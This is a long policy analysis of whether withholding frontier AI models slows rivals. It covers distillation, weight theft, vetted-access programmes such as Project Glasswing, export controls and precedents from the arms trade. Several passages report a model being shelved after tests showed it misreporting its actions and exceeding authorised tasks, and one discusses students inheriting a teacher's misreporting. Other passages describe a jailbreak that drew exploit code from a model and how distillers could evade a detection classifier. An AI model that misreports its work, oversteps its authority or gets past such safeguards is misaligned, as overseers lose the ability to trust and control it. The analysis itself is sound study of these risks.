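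The opposing view is that $I$ is close to $R+F$, so withholding gains almost no time. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that training on text from frontier models gives a student model an easy head start in reasoning, but denies that this is the main driver of Chinese progress or that cutting it off would slow that progress much. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, cites advances that Chinese laboratories made themselves, such as the change in reinforcement learning that was the main source of R1's efficiency, and Moonshot's own method for running many agents at once. He expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese developers but not stop them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation can speed up a follower considerably, but that the campaigns Anthropic described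 in February were of very mixed value.

Benchmark scores can't show how much time withholding buys because, as SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* acknowledges, they don't separate a follower's own progress from what it copied. In SCSP's chart of Epoch AI's index, Chinese models trailed American ones by about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025, and about 9 by that November. American models were on sale throughout, so access to their outputs can't explain those swings by itself.

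ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may provide a better test. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. If ByteDance keeps to this policy, the gap between its models and those of Chinese competitors that still distil would be more direct evidence about $I$ than any estimate so far, though the companies also differ in staff and chips.

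For now, a reasonable estimate is that the outputs save Chinese followers between one and six months. The low end comes from the judgement of people who know the training methods well, and the high end comes from rough conversions of chips into months.

### What still reaches a follower

Keeping a model off the market closes one route. The others remain, and each of them shortens $I$ or ends the lead outright.

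Recorded conversations are the closest substitute for direct access. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists buying users' transcripts from resellers among the methods in Anthropic's September report. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade harder to stop than direct attacks. SCSP describes "transfer stations", relay services that hide who is using an American model, and their operators could easily keep copies of what passes through. A model that never leaves the company has no customer transcripts to sell, but once selected partners use it, their records become worth buying. Partners also pass on its outputs in code they ship or reports they publish, although a follower would collect far less this way than through its own account.

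Published results also help rivals by showing that a capability is achievable. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one laboratory's breakthrough, others work hard to repeat it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with their own within months. A developer that withholds a model but advertises its scores therefore gives rivals a target and some confidence that they can reach it. They still have to work out the method and then complete a new training run, which Epoch AI assumes takes about three months.

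Researchers take methods with them when they change employers, and no restriction on customers affects that. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) includes espionage and returning staff in its list of what Chinese developers obtain from America, along with distillation, smuggled chips and purchased training environments (the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning).

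Stolen weights would give a follower the whole model at once. If thieves copy them $T$ months after the leader finishes, the lead becomes

$$\min(R+W+F,\;I,\;T)$$

With $R=2$, $F=4$ and a theft in month 5, the lead is five months whether or not the leader delays the release, so a developer with weak security gains little from withholding.

### What a few months are worth

AISI regards the gap in cyber capability as time for defenders to use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before similar models circulate without safeguards. This time matters because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Three more months would lengthen AISI's window of four to seven months by 43% to 75%.

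But a delay helps defenders only if they have the model while everyone else waits. In the example with $I=7$, a normal release gives defenders the model in month 2 and the follower matches it in month 6, so defenders have a four-month head start. If the leader withholds the model from everyone until month 5, the follower matches it independently in month 7, and defenders get only two months. If defenders had access from month 2 while the public waited, they would get five. Withholding a model from everyone to help cyber defence can therefore do harm, unless the developer repairs the world's software itself.

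Others want a longer lead so that the leader can slow down and work on safety. tilmanr and Schaeffer care most about how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, and they focus on distillation because it may matter a great deal and looks fixable. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that America could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would also give it more leverage in safety talks with Chinese experts. That goal depends on tighter chip controls as well as on curbing distillation, probably because even on the most generous estimate above, today's gap would grow to only about 13 months.

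A lead of a few months could also widen. Epoch AI expects companies with more chips to increasingly use their best models to speed up their own research. In April 2026, its analyst thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but not decisive. If the effect grows, a company with a three-month head start could begin its next model sooner, which would extend its lead.

An opposing view is that the lead will soon close anyway. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* predicted in 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. It also argued that total computing power mattered more than a lead in models, because it determines how widely a country can use AI. The gaps measured in 2026 count against the prediction, but the argument about computing power still holds. If two countries will soon have equally good models, the one that can run more copies has the advantage, and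 a three-month delay hardly changes that.

The value of a delay of some months depends on the threat. Each month that a powerful hacking tool is not freely available gives some protection against criminals, even if the tool is certain to become available eventually. But a delay does little to change which country ends up with the strongest AI if the follower later makes up the lost time.

Withholding might even shorten a developer's later leads. Zhang reportedly argued that distillation lets a follower keep closing the gap but makes it hard to overtake the leader. A follower that loses access to the leader's strongest models has more reason to build its own reinforcement learning systems. Once it has them, it needs less time to match the next model without distillation.

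## Releasing a smaller model trained from a withheld one

A developer can withhold its strongest model and still earn money from it by training a smaller model on the stronger one's outputs and selling access to the smaller one. Customers get a cheaper, faster product, and the strongest model's own answers never leave the company. But a rival can also buy access to the smaller model, so the protection depends on how much of the larger model's skill the smaller one has learned.

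### How the owner trains the smaller model

The developer first trains a large teacher model and keeps it on its own servers. The teacher can write training material for a smaller student model, such as worked solutions to problems. It can also grade the student's attempts, pick out examples worth training on, or supply its probabilities for every next token. The developer trains the student on some mixture of these and sells access to the student.

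The probabilities are the owner's main advantage over an outsider. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out the classic way to use them, in which the student learns from real data and from the teacher at once. For a language model, the loss at one position in a text is

$$\text{loss} = (1-\lambda)\,\big[-\log S(y)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\tau^2 \sum_v T_\tau(v)\,\log\frac{T_\tau(v)}{S_\tau(v)}$$

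The first term is the ordinary training loss, where $S(y)$ is the student's probability for the token $y$ that actually comes next. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The temperature $\tau$ flattens both sets of probabilities by raising each one to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling them to add up to 1, which makes unlikely tokens count for more. Flattening also shrinks the second term's gradient, and the factor $\tau^2$ compensates for this.

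Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.09 and Melbourne 0.01. At $\tau=2$ these become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The student learns the right answer, and also that Sydney is a much more likely mistake than Melbourne. An outsider usually sees only "Canberra". They would need about 100 samples at this point in the text to see "Melbourne" once, and a long answer has thousands of such points.

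Hinton and colleagues showed the value of this extra information using images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test. A smaller one made 146 when trained alone, but only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the small network trained alone had none of the usual protections against memorising its training data.

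An owner can also compute the teacher's probabilities on any text, including text the teacher didn't write, which an outsider buying answers through an API can't do. This allows distillation during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes using a large model, Llama 4 Behemoth, to train a smaller one, Maverick, this way. Running a huge teacher over so much text takes a lot of computation, so Meta limited the extra work by "codistilling" Maverick during pretraining, and ran Behemoth separately only on text it added later.

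### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that improving the teacher model past a certain point made the student worse. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured each model's loss in predicting ordinary text, where lower is better. A teacher's size and the length of its training affected the student only through the teacher's own loss.

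Their formula for the student's loss explains why. Slightly condensed, it is

$$L_S \;=\; L_T \;+\; m\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters, $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on, and $A$, $B$ and the exponents are fitted constants. The second term is the student's difficulty in imitating the teacher. It shrinks with a larger student or more training text, but the multiplier $m$ grows as the teacher improves relative to the student. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second.

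The table uses invented numbers to show the effect. Each student's loss is the teacher's loss plus an imitation penalty, and the strong student's penalties are a fifth of the weak student's.

| Teacher | Teacher's loss | Weak student's loss | Strong student's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.40 | 2.40 + 0.10 = 2.50 | 2.40 + 0.02 = 2.42 |
| Medium | 2.20 | 2.20 + 0.25 = 2.45 | 2.20 + 0.05 = 2.25 |
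| Large | 2.00 | 2.00 + 0.55 = 2.55 | 2.00 + 0.11 = 2.11 |

The weak student learns most from the medium teacher, and the strong student from the large one. A developer with a very large withheld model may therefore get a better small product by distilling from a model of intermediate size. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had proposed that a student's size determines the best size for its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues concluded that the gap in learning ability is what matters, and that a gap in size is only one case of it.

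They also found that ordinary training always catches up with distillation given enough text and computing power, although a larger student needs more of both. A developer that would train a teacher only to produce one student should use the computing power to train the student directly. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or has other uses. A laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research has such a use, so producing the student takes relatively little extra computing power.

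These results come from one kind of training on models far smaller than today's frontier models. The formula fits the measurements to within about 1%, though in some runs the student outperformed its teacher. Predicting ordinary text is different from solving a hard problem over many steps, so the results are only a rough guide to how well reasoning skills transfer.

### Why serving costs can be reason enough

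A developer might choose this arrangement even if nobody ever copied its models, because small models cost much less to run. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses. Behemoth and Maverick each use only some of their parameters for a given token, 288 billion for Behemoth and 17 billion for Maverick.

A request with 10,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output needs about $2 \times 288\text{ billion} \times 12{,}000 = 6.9 \times 10^{15}$ operations on Behemoth and about $4.1 \times 10^{14}$ on Maverick. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 100 trillion useful operations a second, the request takes 69 seconds of chip time on Behemoth, costing about 3.8 cents, and 4 seconds on Maverick, costing about 0.23 cents. For a service with a million requests a day, the difference is about $13 million a year.

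The student also has to earn back the cost of making it. If that cost is $K$ and the two models cost $c_T$ and $c_S$ per request, the student pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{K}{c_T - c_S}$$

requests. With $K$ at $10 million, this takes about 277 million requests, or nine months at a million a day. A popular product gets there much sooner. The example leaves out memory, which favours the small model too: Maverick fits on a single server, while Behemoth has about five times as many parameters to store.

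But a developer can still release a large model that is expensive to serve by charging more for it. OpenAI does this with GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while Sol costs a fifth as much per token, at $2 and $10.

OpenAI's Greg Brockman argues that customers should look at the price per task instead, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. If Sol needed more than five times as many tokens to finish a job, Astra would be cheaper. Some customers will therefore pay for the expensive model. A developer that refuses to sell such a model at any price probably has another reason, such as too few chips, a safety problem or fear of copying.

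### What developers have done

Meta's Behemoth is the best-documented case of an unreleased model being used to train released ones. In April 2025, Meta released Maverick and a smaller model, Scout, and credited their quality to distillation from Behemoth. How much distillation helped is less certain, because Meta claimed "substantial quality improvements" for Maverick but gave no scores for a version trained without Behemoth.

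Meta almost certainly didn't withhold Behemoth to prevent copying. It said it was holding the model back because training wasn't finished, and it published Maverick's weights for anyone to download. Behemoth also wasn't the strongest model of its time. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an early version beat GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several tests but fell behind OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A huge private teacher model evidently doesn't guarantee a leading product, since Maverick ranked 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

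A rumour about Anthropic fits the idea of withholding much better, but the evidence is against it. According to the rumour, Anthropic had finished a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it internal to produce training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* presented this as a dismissal of the rumour. The programmer Simon Willison, who had also seen the rumours, said he had not seen the details Amodei gave anywhere else.

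Amodei had an interest in how people saw Sonnet, but his denial is worded broadly enough to rule out using a larger model to generate training data or grade outputs, as well as training Sonnet on the larger model's output probabilities. The rumour had no comparable first-hand source. His denial covers only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it does not establish whether a larger Opus existed or how Anthropic trained later models.

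A developer can withhold a model for reasons unrelated to copying, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved the planned October release. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra didn't accurately disclose its actions in some tests, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. The New York Times also reported that the model had failed to meet safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

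The evidence for this motive is fairly strong, because OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the decision on the record. Rai gives no indication that the company feared distillation or was using the model as a teacher. OpenAI could still train the same underlying model further to try to correct its behaviour, which would be a second attempt at the product. It could instead distil the withheld model by training a smaller one on its answers, but that would carry a particular risk.

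If a teacher model misreports its work, a student trained to imitate its reports may learn to do the same. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student can inherit a teacher's biases even when the training text is unbiased, though their experiments didn't test this. The developer could check the teacher's reports against records of what it did and train only on the accurate ones. This is harder when the student is trained on the teacher's output probabilities, which contain no individual false statements to remove. So a model withheld for bad behaviour is a less useful teacher than one withheld for its cost.

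### What a rival can still learn from the student

Withholding the teacher denies a rival the teacher's probabilities, its grading and its answers to problems the student can't solve. The rival can still collect everything the student writes. If the student is open-weight, the rival can also compute the student's full probabilities on any text and use the classic distillation loss. Meta kept Maverick's teacher private but released Maverick's weights, which gives outsiders better access to the student than any API customer has.

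The main question is therefore how much skill survives two rounds of distillation. The scaling results suggest an answer indirectly. If a teacher matters only through its own loss, a distilled model should teach as well as an ordinarily trained model with the same loss. By copying the developer's product instead of the withheld model, the rival would then lose only the difference in performance between the two. This goes beyond the setting of the original finding, because Busbridge and colleagues gave their students full probabilities and a rival usually has only text.

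How much withholding hurts a rival would also depend on the rival's own strength. If a developer withholds the large teacher in the table above and sells a model with the medium teacher's loss, a strong rival's model ends up with a loss of 2.25 instead of 2.11. A weak rival is not set back, because it would have learned more from the medium model than from the large one. If frontier models behave similarly, the arrangement would hold back close competitors but do little against distant ones. That may suit a developer worried about its nearest competitor, but not one worried about dangerous skills spreading widely.

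An older result suggests that one round of distillation can preserve most of a teacher's advantage. Hinton and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten speech recognition models and distilled them into a single model, which kept more than 80% of the improvement in accuracy on short slices of sound. If a rival then distilled that model and also kept 80%, the rival's model would have 64% of the original gain. However, the experiment trained the student on the teachers' probabilities and used models of equal size, so a rival copying a small student from its text alone might keep much less.

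A developer might try to limit the loss by leaving its most valuable skill out of the student. Removing the topic from the training material may not be enough to do this. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images they used to distil a digit recogniser. Once they had corrected the student's tendency to avoid answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had evidently learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits. Language models are much more complicated, but a developer that distils with probabilities should still test the student for the missing skill.

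Anthropic's September report suggested that rivals find plenty to copy in models weaker than a developer's best, so a good student model would still help them catch up sooner. A weaker student would help them less but also be worth less to customers.

The developer can measure this trade-off before it releases anything. It would take three copies of a model similar to a rival's, train one on the withheld teacher's answers and one on the student's answers to the same prompts, and give the third the same amount of training without either. If their test scores are $a_T$, $a_S$ and $a_0$, the share of the teacher's benefit that leaks through the student is

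$$r = \frac{a_S - a_0}{a_T - a_0}$$

If the scores are 66, 62 and 50, $r$ is 0.75, so withholding the teacher would deny the rival only a quarter of what it could have learned. Only the developer can run the test, because nobody else has the teacher's answers.

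## Offering the strongest model only to vetted customers

A developer can also sell its strongest model only to buyers it chooses. A rival then can't collect the model's answers simply by opening an account, and the developer still earns money from the model. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and changed the arrangement several times over the following months.

### Claude Mythos Preview

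Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. Anthropic says in the model's system card (a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards) that it first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software would use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It had no plans to offer the model to the general public.

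Anthropic's stated reason was the model's skill at hacking. In a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, nearly all without human guidance. They included some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting.

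The system card adds that Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophe from the model to be low, so its safety policy did not require keeping the model from the public.

On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet security requirements before getting access. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws.

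### The dispute over motive

The April announcement mentions neither distillation nor a shortage of computing power. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi accepted the stated reason, arguing that selling the model openly would have given attackers ways into nearly all the world's software. He contrasted this with GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI initially withheld out of general caution and that turned out to be harmless.

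The business analysis *Release tension* listed several benefits of selective access to the laboratories besides safety. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that it gave both companies "the best of both worlds", because they could keep hacking skills in trusted hands and still make money from them as they considered going public. OpenAI had apparently also criticized Anthropic's restrictions. The security site AppSec Santa (2026) quotes a TechCrunch headline about OpenAI limiting access to its own hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, after "dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos".

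Anthropic's choice of partners suggests that it did not restrict Mythos mainly to stop rivals from copying the model's capabilities. It invited Google to use Mythos, even though Google's Gemini models compete directly with Claude. Anthropic may have worried only about Chinese developers. The restriction did keep the model from them, but it would have done so whatever Anthropic's motive, so it isn't evidence of that concern.

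A shortage of chips is a slightly better explanation, because serving 50 organisations takes far less computing power than serving the public. But $100 million in credits was generous for a company trying to save capacity. If partners sent five tokens for every one they received, each million tokens of output would cost $250 at list prices, including the input, so the credits would cover 400 billion tokens of output. Anthropic also had other ways to ration a popular model. In June, it planned to include the public version in subscriptions for two weeks and then charge for use.

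The price was high, but Anthropic would probably have made more money by selling to everyone than to a short list of customers who started with free credits. The commercial benefit was more likely indirect. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Such demand is useful to a company that sells to large businesses.

### One model under two names

Anthropic's next release is the best evidence for its stated reason. On 9 June it launched a new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for anyone to buy and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners only. Anthropic says they are the same underlying model, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. Anthropic charged the same for either version, $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of output, which was 60% cheaper than Mythos Preview.

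In Fable 5, classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead, and the user gets a notice of the switch. Anthropic's early data showed this happening in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, by its account, Fable 5 performed as well as Mythos 5. (Fable 5 also gives worse answers to prompts about building advanced AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*.)

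Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic put a model of about the same strength on general sale and withheld mainly the skills it had called dangerous. This suggests that it was more worried about misuse than copying, since a company worried mostly about copying would have withheld the coding and reasoning skills that distillers had sought in February.

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release, but only a week later it described its own safeguards as robust enough. It had evidence for the later statement, since outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks) and had found none, although the UK's AISI had made some progress in a short test. Much of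 that testing must have taken place before 2 June, so the earlier statement was probably out of date when Anthropic published it.

Anthropic also gave a safety reason for the distillation classifier, saying that a rival that copied Fable 5 could spread near-frontier abilities without safeguards. The classifier penalizes distillers only mildly, because those it catches still get answers from Opus 4.8, a capable teacher model. They can also see from the notice which answers to throw away and which prompts to reword.

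Only one misuse case in Anthropic's September report involved a Fable or Mythos model. The classifier may be the reason, but rivals may also have preferred cheaper models, or Anthropic may have missed copying that the classifier did not block.

### The export-control order

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government imposed export controls, which are legal limits on giving foreigners access to sensitive technology. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order barred every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers.

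The cause was a jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner. They got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays this down, reporting that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws in the company's tests, and that even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. If those tests are right, attackers could still get elsewhere everything the order took from them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so others with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

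On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

The commitments Anthropic lists include giving the government earlier access to new models for testing, reporting serious jailbreaks quickly, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless coding work more often. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

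### Why nationality is a poor basis for access

Under the June order, access to Fable 5 depended on nationality, so a French engineer working in Texas lost the right to use it while an American in Paris kept it. To enforce such a rule, a developer needs to know each customer's nationality, but a payment card and a network address suggest only where the customer is. API accounts are even harder to check, because an account may belong to a business whose own product serves thousands of people the developer knows nothing about.

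The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), concluded that AI developers and their customers should consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Without records of nationality, a developer that receives an order like this one has to cut off all users, including citizens the order does not cover. To collect those records, the developer has to ask every customer for proof of nationality and ask business customers to get the same proof from their own users.

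A customer's nationality is also a poor guide to risk. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and an American reseller can pass a model's answers to a foreign laboratory. A Canadian nurse asking about a hospital rota poses no threat.

The government first eased its restrictions by approving named organisations. This approach is easier to enforce because the developer already knows who they are and can make each one responsible for its own staff. But it left out customers that Anthropic had vetted. On 30 June the company was still negotiating access for other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, some of which presumably had critical systems to repair.

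### Who gets in, and what the companies check

Anthropic has kept the two-version arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest restricted version, which uses the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Because the model and the price are the same, neither saving chips nor charging more can explain why Anthropic still vets Mythos buyers.

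In October, Anthropic replaced invitations to Glasswing with applications to a wider Cyber Verification Program, and moved existing Glasswing partners into the new programme's top tier. Biologists have a separate programme. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans software for flaws, can use Mythos without joining either programme.

| Route to Mythos | Intended for | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
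| Defense Access | Security teams | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws |
| Red Team Access | Testers with permission to attack a system | Simulated attacks, writing exploits |
| Specialized Access | Former Glasswing partners and others testing critical infrastructure | Authorised attacks on such systems, research on the most severe techniques |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists | Advanced biology work |
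| Claude Security | Business customers on Enterprise plans | Receiving a list of flaws and suggested fixes |

OpenAI's scheme for cybersecurity is similar. Axios reports that it vets both individual researchers and organisations, and gives approved users a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards so they can find bugs, study malware and analyse attacks. OpenAI used vetting for a different purpose with GPT-5.6, planning the preview for trusted partners only as a short stage before general release. For GPT-6 Astra, it relied on stronger safeguards in a general release, much as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

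The companies vet some applicants more closely than others. Glasswing's second group had to meet security requirements. The Cyber Verification Program seems to have been quicker, at least early on, when it covered only Anthropic's less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa describes being blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon. A few hours is enough time to confirm an applicant's name and employer, but not to find out who else will see the model's answers.

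Since June, Anthropic has also required 30-day storage of all prompts and answers on Mythos-class models, including Fable, and has promised not to train on them. It wanted the records partly to catch attacks spread over many requests, and distillation follows the same pattern. Anthropic has since loosened the rule for some customers. Eligible security customers who already had an exemption from data storage can keep it for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic has a system ready that would run its automatic monitoring on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

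An arrangement in which Anthropic doesn't hold customers' records helps companies that can't store confidential code on someone else's servers, but it makes it harder to compare accounts to spot distillation.

### How well vetting prevents copying

Vetting makes it much harder to hide an attempt to copy a model. The copying campaigns that Anthropic reported in February spread 16 million exchanges across fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. A rival that had gained access through one Glasswing partner would have to run the same number through a single customer whose identity Anthropic knew.

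The rival might give itself away by what it asks for. Anthropic provided Mythos Preview only for defensive cybersecurity, so a partner that suddenly wanted thousands of worked mathematics problems would stand out. High volume alone wouldn't be suspicious, since partners scan enormous amounts of code automatically.

Restricting access also improves a developer's legal position. Answers that go to 200 named organisations under a duty of confidentiality would be close to a trade secret, unlike answers sold to the public. Glasswing only partly fits this description, because Anthropic encouraged partners to share what they learned, and a fix for open-source software is public as soon as someone applies it.

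The main weakness is that each partner is another place from which text or passwords can escape. If each partner has an independent chance $p$ of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among $n$ partners is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1%, that comes to about 39% for 50 partners and 87% for 200. The 1% is only an illustration, but the figure rises with the number of partners, which is a problem for a programme that is meant to grow. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced cyber capabilities.

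A leak could also be large. Glasswing's credits could buy 400 billion tokens of output, four times what Epoch AI estimates MiniMax may have collected from Claude. A thief who stole a quarter of the partners' records would have as much text as MiniMax, though most of it would be about software flaws. Anthropic couldn't get that text back by canceling a stolen password.

Anthropic has since found a way to widen access while giving out less text. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run Mythos in the background and return only a specific product, such as a security alert or a suggested fix. The customer never writes a prompt for the model. The design is meant to prevent misuse, but it also makes distillation harder, because a distiller can't ask for a worked solution to any problem they choose. They could still submit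 program after program and collect the fixes, and pairs of faulty and corrected code are useful for training a model to repair software.

These protections apply only to what Mythos can do and Fable can't. Outside cybersecurity and biology, the difference is small. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. A rival that wants a better general coding model can try to distil Fable without getting past the vetting.

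Anthropic kept a model's general abilities from the public only during the nine weeks before Fable 5 went on sale. This delay in release could have added at most about two months to its lead. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months of June.

### Who loses when the developer chooses

Vetting gives a developer power over its customers' markets. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had Mythos Preview from the first day, while smaller competitors had to lobby for it or wait. Axios suggested watching whether companies with access would start building products the others couldn't match. The August tools may strengthen the same companies, because Anthropic is building Mythos into products its existing partners already sell, though any security vendor can register interest.

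Outsiders have trouble judging whether the selection is fair. Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). It may have a good reason, since a public list would show attackers which organisations to target for access. But without a list, a company that Anthropic turned down can't compare itself with those it accepted.

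Restricting access also hurts researchers. At its launch, Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biologist who paid for the stronger model got the weaker one for much of their work. Anthropic planned to lift this restriction for only a small number of scientists at first. Vetting tends to favour people with a well-known employer, because an institution is easier to check than a person. An independent researcher, or one in a country where the developer has few contacts, may be just as trustworthy but have no simple way to prove it.

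Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be best suited to run large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could choose partners without a commercial interest in the result. The June order is a reason to be cautious about giving governments much say in it, because a government can also exclude people for reasons that have little to do with the risk they pose.

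## Weaker export versions of weapons, chips and encryption as precedents

Selling a weaker AI model while keeping the stronger one resembles an old practice in the arms trade. The maker keeps the full version for itself and its closest allies, and sells everyone else a deliberately weakened one. This practice has had mixed results, which suggest what a weaker public model would need to stop rivals from copying the stronger one's capabilities.

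### Soviet tanks

The Soviet Union built cheaper, simpler versions of its weapons for export. These became known in the West as "monkey models" through the writings of the defector Viktor Suvorov. The T-72M, an export version of the T-72 tank, had weaker armour than the Soviet army's own tanks, and Iraq's T-72s mostly fired older, less effective shells. These cuts saved money and kept the best armour away from Western engineers, who might get to examine a captured tank or one owned by a country that had changed sides.

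The tanks sold widely. In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces destroyed many Iraqi T-72s and lost very few of their own tanks. The downgrade explains only part of this, because Iraq also had worse night sights, less training and little protection from air attack. Selling weaker tanks still suited Moscow, because buyers had no practical way to add the missing armour and many had few other suppliers.

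### A fighter nobody bought and a fighter nobody could buy

The United States tried to export a weaker fighter aircraft but failed to sell any. President Carter wanted to restrain arms exports, and in January 1980 his administration invited manufacturers to develop an "intermediate" fighter for foreign buyers, better than the ageing F-5E but worse than the F-16. *The Export Fighter Program* (Kelly, 1986) describes how General Dynamics met the requirement with the F-16/79, an F-16 fitted with the J79, an older, heavier and less powerful engine. Thrust fell from 24,000 to 19,000 pounds, and combat radius fell from 500 nautical miles to about 400.

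Washington approved 42 countries as possible customers, and none placed a firm order. Venezuela tested the F-16/79 in flight and then asked for the F-16. According to Blose's *US Arms Transfer Policy and the F-X*, Peru had also shown interest, but the head of its air force cancelled his appointment with the American sales team when he learned it wasn't offering the full F-16.

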